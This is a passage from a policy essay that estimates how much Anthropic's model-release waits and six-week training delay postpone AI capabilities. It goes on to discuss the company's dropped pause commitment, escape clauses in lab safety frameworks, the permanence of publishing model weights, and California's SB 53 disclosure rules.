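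| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

So the first milestone moves back by roughly one waiting period and the second by up to two. These figures are very uncertain and assume that the company keeps the 14-day wait throughout, and that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland calls the second assumption generous, because Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might therefore avoid the wait by giving its researchers a series of slightly better models.

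The six-week training delay does much less. Lifland estimates it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the next model will start training late but can presumably benefit from what researchers learn in the meantime.

Anthropic wanted the delay mainly to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, rather than to postpone capabilities. Amodei explains this in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Improving security before training means the protections are in place before there is a model to steal. The estimate of two to three days covers only how much the delay slows AI, so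 it excludes this security benefit.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of training and moved on to other work. Another replied that faking such a public pause would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. The outside evaluators now working with Anthropic should be able to answer the question better than either reader.

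The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for the whole industry. The Straits Times sees the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, but it can also shorten the wait as long as it is voluntary.

### Companies can revise promises but not releases

Anthropic has already withdrawn a larger promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. One executive said it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

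Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic said the new version kept what had worked and made the company more accountable. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every laboratory's safety promises as worthless. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, even though it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. But the delay shows only what the company chose to do then, and different management or a closer race could lead to a different choice.

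Other companies have also left themselves room to relax their rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Karnofsky recommended similar escape clauses so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones.

Escape clauses work badly when a rival's step is irreversible. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a dangerous model and another uses an escape clause to relax its own rule in response. The first company cannot take the model back, so the second can keep citing the release indefinitely, and an exception that both may have thought temporary becomes the normal standard.

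A company that promises not to publish a model's weights has to keep that promise every year, because publishing them even once is permanent. If there were a one-in-five chance each year that new managers, investors or rivals would make it give in, the chance that it would publish within five years would be about 67%.

Companies still need to be able to revise their rules. Karnofsky expected many early tests and protections to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a company that learns a danger was imaginary should be free to lift its restrictions. But a company can relax a rule and take the forbidden step on the same day. It could avoid this by announcing any relaxation several months before it takes effect, while still tightening its rules immediately. Laws usually take longer to change than company policies, although the US government moved to drop its export rule on model weights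 only four months after issuing it.

Zhang notes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about these dangers rather than particular safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it. This discourages quiet revisions, but a company could still publish a model's weights before explaining why it had relaxed its rule against doing so.
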